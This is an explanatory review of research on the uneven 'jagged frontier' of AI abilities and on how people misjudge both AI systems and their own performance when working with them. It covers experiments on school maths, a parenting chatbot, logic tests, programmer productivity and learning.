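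The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly, which does not match what people find easy and hard. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the 2023 business case is a poor guide to what current models cannot do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has surpassed human experts on many well-defined tasks with checkable results. But the frontier is still jagged, and models remain weak at long tasks, genuinely new problems and their own calibration.

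The experiment's findings about the consultants have held up better. These were experienced professionals doing work close to their daily jobs, and *AI and jobs* notes that they often failed to recognise when the AI was likely to mislead them. Those who worked with it actively, by dividing up the job or passing the work back and forth, coped better than those who used it passively.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats the problem as finding where a model is reliable. A model may answer one question correctly and then get a very similar one wrong with equal confidence. Even if its average accuracy is excellent, users will find it hard to use well if they can't tell which kinds of questions it answers reliably.

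### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

People expect someone who fails an easy task to fail harder ones, and someone who succeeds at a hard task to manage easier ones. This works well for judging people. For example, a job applicant who can't add up a column of figures probably can't do the company accounts. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI the same way, which is the human projection mentioned earlier.

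Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the method works. Suppose an agent may be able or weak, with even odds. Able agents pass easy tasks 95 per cent of the time and hard ones 60 per cent. Weak agents pass 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the agent fails an easy task, the chance that it is able is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11

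because able agents fail easy tasks 5 per cent of the time and weak ones 40 per cent. The other cases follow in the same way.

| What the agent did | How often able agents do this | How often weak agents do this | Chance that the agent is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed an easy task | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Failed a hard task | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Passed an easy task | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Passed a hard task | 60% | 10% | 86% |

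Mistakes on easy tasks and successes on hard ones reveal the most about ability. This is a sound assumption about people, and the statistical models behind standardised school tests are based on the same idea.

Suppose that AI systems also come in able and weak kinds, but that the able ones pass 90 per cent of all tasks and the weak ones 60 per cent, whether or not people find the tasks hard. After any failure, the chance that the system is able is then 20 per cent (0.10 / 0.50), and after any success it is 60 per cent. Someone who uses the table will underrate a system that fails an easy task and overrate one that passes a hard task. After a single hard success, the table also gives the system a 90 per cent chance of passing the next easy task, when the correct figure is 78 per cent.

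Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who do this only in part. In their model, the difficulty a person expects a task to have for an AI is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. They derive this from a person who takes human difficulty as a first guess and then adjusts it using a blurred impression of what the AI really finds hard. The blurrier the impression, the closer λ is to 1. In principle, then, experience could reduce human projection by making the impression sharper.

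Projecting the human pattern of abilities onto an AI can be a reasonable place to start for a new user, who knows very little about how the AI works. Its main advantage is speed. Someone who treats twenty kinds of task as unrelated has to learn twenty separate success rates, which takes 600 checked answers if each rate takes thirty. Someone who assumes a single underlying ability can reach a conclusion after a handful, though it may be wrong.

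### School mathematics

To test whether people judge AI in this way, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for the average adult, and failed about one in five whether people found them easy or hard.

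Next, 911 people solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups earned money for accurate estimates. Only about a quarter of those judging ChatGPT had ever used an AI system, so the results mostly show what people expect of AI before they have used it.

The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 per cent, which is almost exactly right. But participants expected it to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 65 per cent of the hardest, when its real success rate hardly varied. They could hardly tell which problems it would solve. When a participant was 10 percentage points more confident about one problem than another, ChatGPT was only 0.6 points more likely to have solved it. For estimates about people, the same difference in confidence went with a 5.8-point difference in the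 chance of success.

Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one more problem and revised their estimate for a different, hard one. They raised it more after a success if the problem they had seen was hard for people, and lowered it more after a failure if that problem was easy for people. The researchers' regressions imply that the revisions differed between easy and hard problems by about 13 percentage points after a success and 5 points after a failure. These differences didn't help participants because ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people.

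The same reasoning might have worked better for other systems. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard on the problems. GPT-4 solved nearly all the easy ones and did only slightly worse on the hard ones. Bard's success rate fell by roughly 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, close to the slope that participants had expected of ChatGPT. Their estimates would have been too high for Bard at every difficulty level, but participants would have been right to expect more trouble with hard problems. Whether human projection misleads people therefore depends on the system, and users can't know in advance which kind they have.

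### Sixty decisions with the results shown

One example is very little to learn from, but in their second study Dreyfuss and Raux gave people feedback on 60 decisions, which makes it the closest of these studies to learning by use. Participants saw 30 problems that are easy for people and 30 that are hard for people, with a coloured border to mark the type. For each one they chose whether a random person or the AI should solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded and earned a few cents if it had. At the end they made the same choice for ten more problems of each type, with more money at stake.

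The researchers selected easy and hard problems so that the AI solved 66 per cent of each type. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best choice was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

Half the participants saw an AI called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw the same system described as a "black box", without the human touches. Dreyfuss and Raux expected Morgan to encourage human projection, a narrow form of anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to nonhuman things). People can expect an AI to be good at what people are good at without believing that it has a mind.

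In the Morgan group, 34 per cent ended up choosing the AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. Fifty-five per cent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group.

The table gives participants' average estimates of how often the AI and people would succeed, before and after the 60 decisions.

| | True rate | Morgan: before | Morgan: after | Black box: before | Black box: after |
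|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on easy problems | 66% | 89% | 71% | 75% | 61% |
| AI on hard problems | 66% | 79% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| People on easy problems | 78% | 75% | 72% | 74% | 69% |
| People on hard problems | 23% | 53% | 48% | 49% | 42% |

Participants clearly learned from the results. The Morgan group initially overestimated the AI by 23 percentage points on easy problems, but by only 5 points at the end. That error was still enough to make their decision worse, because they now thought the AI and people were about equally good at easy problems, when people were 12 points better. Participants learned much less about how badly people do on hard problems, because they gave most of those to the AI and saw few human attempts.

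Human projection can explain why people use AI for every task. Someone who fully believes that performance depends on a single ability, and who sees an AI beat people on hard problems, will conclude that it must also beat them on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that using the AI for only one type of task is never a stable choice for such a person, even when it is the best choice. Not using it at all is always stable, because someone who doesn't try an AI sees no evidence that would change their mind. Dreyfuss and Raux also show that when AI improves over time, such people adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

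Over-adoption lowered the success rate only modestly in this experiment. Using the AI for everything gives a success rate of 66 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the best split (the average of 78 and 66), or about one extra mistake over the twenty final problems. Using people for everything would have been much worse, with a success rate of about 50 per cent. The researchers chose the success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible, so the 34 per cent is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

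Luck probably played a part as well. Members of the Morgan group gave an average of 14 easy problems to the AI and 16 to people. With samples that small, the AI's record will look better than people's more than one time in five, even though people are better, so some participants would have over-adopted the AI even without preconceptions. But luck doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, which remained at about 20 points when the researchers adjusted for the Morgan group's higher starting expectations.

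The figures of 34 and 15 per cent come from a second sample of only 117 people. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for 300 to 320 participants, and the first sample had 309. In that sample too, fewer people over-adopted the black box than Morgan, but the black-box group did not make the best choice more often. The finding about over-adoption is therefore firmer than the finding about better choices. Raux repeated the experiment with the labels "grade school" and "high school" because many participants in the first sample seemed to have misjudged which problems people found hard. Raux also predicted in the plan that presentation would matter less to people who knew AI well, because experience would have given them a firmer picture of it. About 43 per cent of the second sample had ever used AI, too few to test this properly.

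### Car seats and baby food

Human projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux's third study used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to answers that people have checked, so its information is sound, but it sometimes answers a question the parent didn't ask. When two parents asked which car seat to buy, one got advice on where in the car to install it and the other got a comparison of baby food brands.

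Both answers are useless, but the second is a stranger mistake. The researchers collected five such pairs of real conversations. Parents rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, and estimated how likely a reasonable human was to misunderstand the question in the same way. For the car seat question, the median estimate was 13 per cent for the installation advice and 0.5 per cent for the baby food.

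Then 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive read three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw more reasonable mistakes and half saw stranger ones. After the first mistake, people who saw a strange one put the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly about 14 points lower than the others did. At the end, 39 per cent of the group that saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second had used Dewey. That is about six people against fifteen, so the difference in use is weak evidence on its own.

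Both groups judged the same chatbot, and parents rate most of its answers as very useful. The baby food answer would be a sign of confusion or worse in a human adviser, but Dewey matches texts by a numerical score, so the answer shows only that the score sometimes produces a bad match. However, the participants watched other people's conversations, and two of the five went badly, which is probably a higher failure rate than a regular user would see. Someone who had asked Dewey twenty questions of their own might give less weight to one odd reply.

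One remedy would be to change the AI instead of the user. Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that developers who train models on human ratings might give extra weight to the mistakes that damage trust most. A model trained this way might make as many errors as before, but people would find them less surprising.

### When the better model is harder to predict

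*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a wider range than school problems or parenting questions, with 79 kinds of task that included law, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments.

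For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an LLM's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly, such as when the first was about a television comedy and the second was about arithmetic. The researchers had to search for pairs that did change people's estimates, but these changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict them with an AUC of 0.81. People changed their estimates more often after mistakes than after successes. BERT predicted an average chance of a change of 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

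Some of these inferences were wrong. People who saw Llama-2, a model from Meta, solve an economics problem became more confident about its arithmetic, but it then got a simple sum wrong. In another case, Llama-2 correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions, then failed an almost identically worded question.

This kind of mistake can make a stronger model less reliable in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it every kind of problem, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

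If the three kinds of question are equally common, then for every three questions the first model's user gets one right answer and no wrong ones, while the second model's user gets two right answers and one wrong one. The second user has a higher error rate even though the second model is at least as good on every question. That user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

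Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, matched the real answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. When they weighted mistakes for a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it is right, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

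The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The scores in the cautious case differ by about one percentage point and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain much of the gap. The scores also measure how good people's guesses were, and don't reward a model for making fewer mistakes. With wrong answers weighted so heavily, a model's score is almost entirely the average doubt people had about the questions it got wrong. That doubt was about 40 per cent for every model, so people put the chance of a correct answer at roughly 60 per cent when the answer was in fact wrong, whether it came from GPT-4 or from a system that failed far more often. The evidence supports the more modest claim that people were no better at predicting the strongest model's mistakes than the weakest one's.

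Each participant also saw only one answer before guessing, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's inferences may change as they come to understand LLMs better. People can also underestimate AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that they often do so most in the work where they would gain most from using it.

### Bidding for the use of an AI

If failing at an easy task damages an AI's reputation more than failing at a hard one, people should pay less to use an AI that fails at easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants first watched an AI try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and guessed each time whether it would succeed. The diagrams ranged from a chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches.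 The researchers arranged for the AI to fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the AI. Under these rules, it is best to bid exactly what the chance is worth. A risk-neutral bidder, who cares only about average winnings, would bid the success rate they had just seen times $0.50 if they expected that rate to continue.

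| Errors seen | Risk-neutral bid | Actual average bid | Success rate that the actual bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 30% | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids were low throughout and fell by only 6 cents, while the risk-neutral bid fell by 20 cents. They appear at first to have badly underrated a tool that had just succeeded nine times out of ten.

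There are good reasons for caution about that reading. Many people would rather keep a certain 30 cents than gamble it on a likely 50, and this risk aversion lowers bids whatever people believe about the AI. Success also depended on the instructions bidders wrote for each diagram, whereas the earlier successes had come from someone else's instructions. Someone who expected their own instructions to work only 60 per cent of the time would have been right to bid $0.27 after one error in ten, which was the average bid. But the same person should have bid $0.21 after three errors and $0.15 after five, so doubts about one's own instructions explain the low bids better than they explain the small differences between them. The small differences may reflect what people already thought of AI, since ten examples are not many and a person with settled views has reason not to revise them completely.

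Failures on easy tasks made little difference to bids. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on the simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on the complex ones. The gap was about one cent before rounding and was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted clearly lower bids after failures on the simple diagrams.

This result is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's. In the mathematics study, an easy failure lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, which is worth 2.5 cents on a 50-cent prize. Bids in the diagram experiment moved by less than a third of what the success rates implied, so the expected penalty shrinks to about one cent. Anthis and colleagues observed a penalty of about that size but could not distinguish it from zero. They did find a small penalty for easy mistakes when they asked participants how useful they expected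 AI to be. So human projection may well affect what people believe about an AI, even if its effect on what they pay for the AI is too small to detect.

A later analysis of the data found that one group did react. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. Perhaps the first group had never heard that AI fails at unexpected tasks. But the survey measured only reading and watching, so the result doesn't show whether using AI has the same effect, and patterns that researchers find only after the main analysis often fail to replicate.

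Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a jagged frontier matches what people expect and how clearly they can see it. A pocket calculator is quite unlike a person, since it multiplies perfectly and can't hold a conversation, but people can easily predict what it will do. In the diagram experiment, the mistakes were all at one end of the scale and the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so even the unexpected pattern was easy to spot. Real failures are seldom so easy to spot. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), a group at the University of Utah sorted questions into categories, picked out those where an LLM often went wrong, and found some failure patterns that people could learn. Anthis and colleagues propose a further experiment in which the mistakes depend on something people would hardly notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's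 labels. They expect such hidden patterns to put people off more than easy mistakes do.

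## Does working with AI distort people's view of their own performance?

After finishing a piece of work with an AI, people can misjudge how many of their answers are right, how much time the AI saved them, or how much they could now do without it. They tend to overestimate the first two, though not always because of the AI. The evidence on the third is mixed.

### Twenty problems from a law-school test

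Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, used 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. One problem gives a short argument about fooling a lie detector and asks which of five statements its author implies. In the first study, 246 adults in the United States worked through the problems using ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had answered correctly.

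People using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. Fernandes and colleagues round this overestimate of 3.5 problems to four. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it.

To estimate how much ChatGPT had helped, the researchers compared these scores with those of 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI for a study that Jansen and colleagues published in 2021. That group averaged 9.45, so the gain was also about 3.5 problems. But the group was tested years earlier, and people were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The gain is large enough to show that ChatGPT helps with such problems despite these limitations, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT makes people overrate themselves.

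In the second study, the researchers recruited 500 more people and gave half of them ChatGPT, using the other half as a comparison group. They promised everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own score, and analysed the results of 452 participants.

| | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
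| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, people without AI overestimated themselves about as much as those with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored 3.6 problems higher on average, and their estimates were 3.5 problems higher. Confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally poorly in both groups (an AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* illustrates the work of Fernandes and colleagues with a diagram in which AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment, but only the weaker comparison, with the 2021 sample, supports that reading.

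The second comparison is also imperfect. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their access to ChatGPT.

Participants in the first study also answered most of the same questions before and after the 20 problems, so comparing their answers shows how an hour or less of use affected their opinions.

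| | Before | After | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Own score without ChatGPT | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (2021 sample) |
| ChatGPT's score on its own | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

None of the estimates became noticeably more accurate, and two became less accurate. The last row is noisy because a few people gave impossible answers above 20, and the researchers did not test whether the changes were larger than chance would produce. Still, participants overrated ChatGPT by about as much as they overrated their own work with it, so much of their error about themselves may have come from misjudging the tool.

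### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most, while the best performers tend to underestimate themselves. They argued that weak performers lack the skill to notice their own mistakes. Critics reply that much of this Dunning-Kruger effect could be a statistical artefact. If everyone guessed that they had scored 14 out of 20, the weakest would overestimate and the strongest would underestimate, even though all of them were equally bad at judging themselves.

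Fernandes and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect survives when people work with an AI. They used a model with two parts:

actual share correct = Φ(θ)

believed share correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is a person's skill, and Φ is the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion between 0 and 1. The bias b is how much the group as a whole overrates itself. The noise σ measures how poorly people's estimates follow their skill. If σ is 1, everyone overrates their skill by the same amount. If σ is above 1, estimates bunch towards the middle, which produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern when b is positive.

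In the first study, the model's estimates were σ = 1.78 and b = 0.23 for the 2021 sample, and σ = 1.01 and b = 0.45 for people with ChatGPT. Putting these values into the formula gives the following beliefs.

| Actual score | Believed score without AI | Believed score with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 70% | 66% | 83% |
| 90% | 80% | 96% |

Without AI, weak performers overrate themselves and strong ones underrate themselves, but with ChatGPT everyone overrates themselves. In the second study, noise was again lower with AI (1.13, compared with 1.53 without it), but this time bias was about the same in both groups.

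The Dunning-Kruger effect vanished because ChatGPT made everyone's scores more alike, not because weak performers became better judges of themselves. Nobody in the first study got more than 16 problems right, and over half the participants scored 14, 15 or 16. When most people submit roughly the same answers from the same source, their scores reflect little of their own skill, and there is little variation for their self-assessments to track. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people with AI may have become equally skilled while remaining unaware of how well they were doing. The result also depends on the statistical model. In the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, a difference that the model attributes to the general bias.

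### People who say they know AI well

The participants with ChatGPT also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (the correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second), but they did not solve more problems. Overestimation was more weakly linked to the other two parts of the questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical application, and the link was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

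In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". This claim is stronger than the evidence. Self-rated technical understanding had a correlation of 0.2 with overestimation, so it accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. Nobody tested what the participants knew about AI, and people who overrate their knowledge will probably overrate their scores too. The researchers also didn't give the questionnaire to the people working without AI, so people who claim to understand AI might overrate themselves whether or not they are using it.

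The six-month panel in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* offers only suggestive evidence. Between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German university of applied sciences volunteered for each of three waves, and there was no control group. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48 per cent of answers were right, while the share of people who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher. But the accuracy figure covers everyone, while only people who had used ChatGPT for a problem answered the question about belief. The gap grew with the difficulty of the problem, but this is not evidence that it grew with months of use.

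### Programmers and the time they save

Judging how much time an AI saves is harder than judging a test score, because people do a job only once and never see how long it would have taken with or without the AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this directly for METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

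| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, afterwards believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. After months of work, some of it in a tool that was new to more than half of them, their estimate of the time AI saved had fallen by only four percentage points, from 24% to 20%.

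Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, whether or not they used AI, so they knew quite well which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI would affect the total time.

The programmers would have had trouble discovering this slowdown on their own. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. A 19 per cent difference is too small to detect in a sample like that, even though the programmers recorded their times. METR could detect it only by pooling all 246 tasks and adjusting for their difficulty, and even then the estimated slowdown ranged from 2 to 39 per cent.

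Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI among the likely causes of the slowdown. Even on tasks where AI was allowed, the programmers were free not to use it, and they would presumably have stopped if they had known it was slowing them down. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The researchers found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

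Other evidence on programmers mostly points in the same direction. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a study by Stray and colleagues of 703 code repositories at a Norwegian public agency. Programmers there felt more productive with AI assistants, although their measured activity did not rise significantly. But counts of code changes are a poor measure of productivity, so the programmers could have been right. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds that gains reported by users and vendors exceed independently measured ones by up to 70 percentage points. It attributes the gap between METR's trial and Anthropic's study of its own staff to the method of measurement alone, since both involved models of similar age. This conclusion is too strong because the two groups also did different work.

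People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelance programmers wrote a small, self-contained program. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 56 per cent faster but guessed that they had gained about 35 per cent. People in METR's trial guessed a gain of 20 per cent, although AI had slowed them down. Because people guessed a moderate gain in both trials, they may have been reporting a general impression of AI more than anything they had noticed about their own work.

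### What happened after the METR trial

The slowdown itself is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18 per cent less time with AI (uncertainty range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges include no effect.

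METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many programmers stayed out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking". The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also kept some people away.

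If the figure for the returning programmers is roughly right, AI was by then saving them about 20 per cent of their time, as they had wrongly believed it was earlier in 2025. Their belief would have come true because the tools improved, without them learning anything about their own speed. METR's February report compares times with and without AI but does not compare them with what the programmers believed, so it is no evidence on whether their judgment improved.

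The refusals also make the problem harder to correct, because a programmer who never works without AI has no unassisted work to compare with. The people most convinced of AI's value are the least likely to collect evidence against it.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. People who used AI more reported larger gains, which might be accurate, since heavy users may have more suitable work or more skill. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowledge of the 2025 trial. If that is right, reading about a measurement restrained their estimates more than using AI did. It is equally possible that they overcorrected, or that AI helps less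 with their work.

Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Two tasks with a chatbot

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to have experience with AI and then measured how well they judged its benefits, which none of the studies above did. It used small everyday tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, adding 27 and 56 or editing a sentence. Its three studies had 2,691 participants in all.

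The study first found that people expect too much of chatbots. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did the tasks.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided speed well, but their predictions of their speed with AI were off by a factor of two. On the easier half of the tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working without it. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, and people seem to leave out this time when they imagine asking an AI for help.

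In the last study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that the tasks would be faster without it, although on average such tasks were. The researchers had considered that people might be miscalibrated only because AI was unfamiliar to them. If so, doing two tasks with it should have helped, but their calibration got worse.

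This is the most direct evidence that use can make people's judgment of their own efficiency worse, but it comes from comparing two kinds of experience. People who had just added two numbers in their heads had learned how quick that is, so part of the difference may come from their judgment improving. The experience was also very brief, and nobody had a clock to compare the two ways of working. People with a clock might quickly learn which is faster.

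### Practising with AI and performing without it

Students who do well on homework with an AI's help may think they have mastered the subject. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who used ChatGPT did 48 per cent better than a control group on mathematics practice, but 17 per cent worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who practised with unrestricted access to an LLM did not recognise that they later performed worse without it.

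More recent experiments mostly fail to find this overconfidence. In a doctoral dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, Ballotti (2026) had students watch a statistics lecture and then practise with AI throughout, with AI only after a delay, or without AI. The students then predicted their scores on a test they would take unaided. Those who had AI throughout predicted significantly lower scores than those who had none. Practising with AI also harmed their results, so their lower predictions were at least in the right direction.

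*Beyond Access* (2026) reports a similar result from a small study of one statistics course. Students with unrestricted access to an LLM tended to be underconfident, those without one tended to be overconfident, and those who used an LLM with guidance were best calibrated. The researchers call the calibration results exploratory.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly assigned whether each student could use AI. A week later, all the students took a test without help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher, from a base of 50 per cent. Right after the test, all the students estimated their own score and what they would have scored in the other group.

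Students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score by 25.5 points. Those who had been allowed to use it thought it had raised theirs by 3.0, which is very close to the real effect. That effect is uncertain by about four points either way, but no plausible value is near 25. A single session of use seems to have corrected a large overestimate, without any feedback on the answers.

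The students who had been allowed AI may have looked well calibrated because they were reluctant to credit a chatbot with their own results and the true effect happened to be small. They still thought AI had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points, not much less than the 14.2 estimated by students who had not been allowed it. If they had learned how little AI helps on such a test, they should have expected it to help their classmates little too.

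Both groups underestimated their scores, guessing that they had answered about 37 per cent of the questions correctly when the average was 51. Students with AI felt no more knowledgeable than the others at the end of the study session, although they scored 7.2 points higher on a test immediately afterwards. It probably matters that most of them had used the AI to explain things rather than to write the essay for them. Students who copy out finished answers might judge their own knowledge differently.

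### Why it pays to know one's own ability

In the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues, participants who were better calibrated about their own ability gained more from the AI. All participants knew that their AI assistant was better than the average human at judging ages but worse than the best, so whether to follow it depended on how good they were themselves, which they were not told.

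Suppose the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to a person's own. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time will disagree with it on 45 photographs out of 100, and the AI will be right on 30 of those, so this person should follow the AI and get 75 right instead of 60. Someone who is right 85 per cent of the time will disagree with it on about 32 photographs and be right on 21 of them, so this person should keep their own answers. If each believed they had the other's accuracy, the first would ignore the AI and still get 60 right, and the second would follow it and drop from 85 to 75.

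Real participants could do better than this by weighing how sure they and the AI were about each photograph, but that also requires knowing how reliable their own confidence is. Among participants of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20 per cent more from the AI. The participants who gained most were those who had low ability and were aware of it.

Weaker participants also tended to be worse calibrated, so many of the people who could gain most from the AI overruled it when they should have followed its advice. The researchers used a statistical model to project that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it did.

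Professionals can have the same difficulty. Caplin and colleagues modelled their experiment on one by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists' accuracy did not improve when they got help from an AI that was better than about three-quarters of them. The radiologists used the AI's predictions but combined them badly with their own judgment.

### Possible causes

Expectation is the cause with the best experimental support. Fernandes and colleagues cite several experiments in which people overestimated the benefit of a sham AI system. The sham gave no help, so the belief that it helped must have come from what people expect of AI. The METR trial also fits this explanation, since the programmers' estimates afterward were almost the same as their forecasts.

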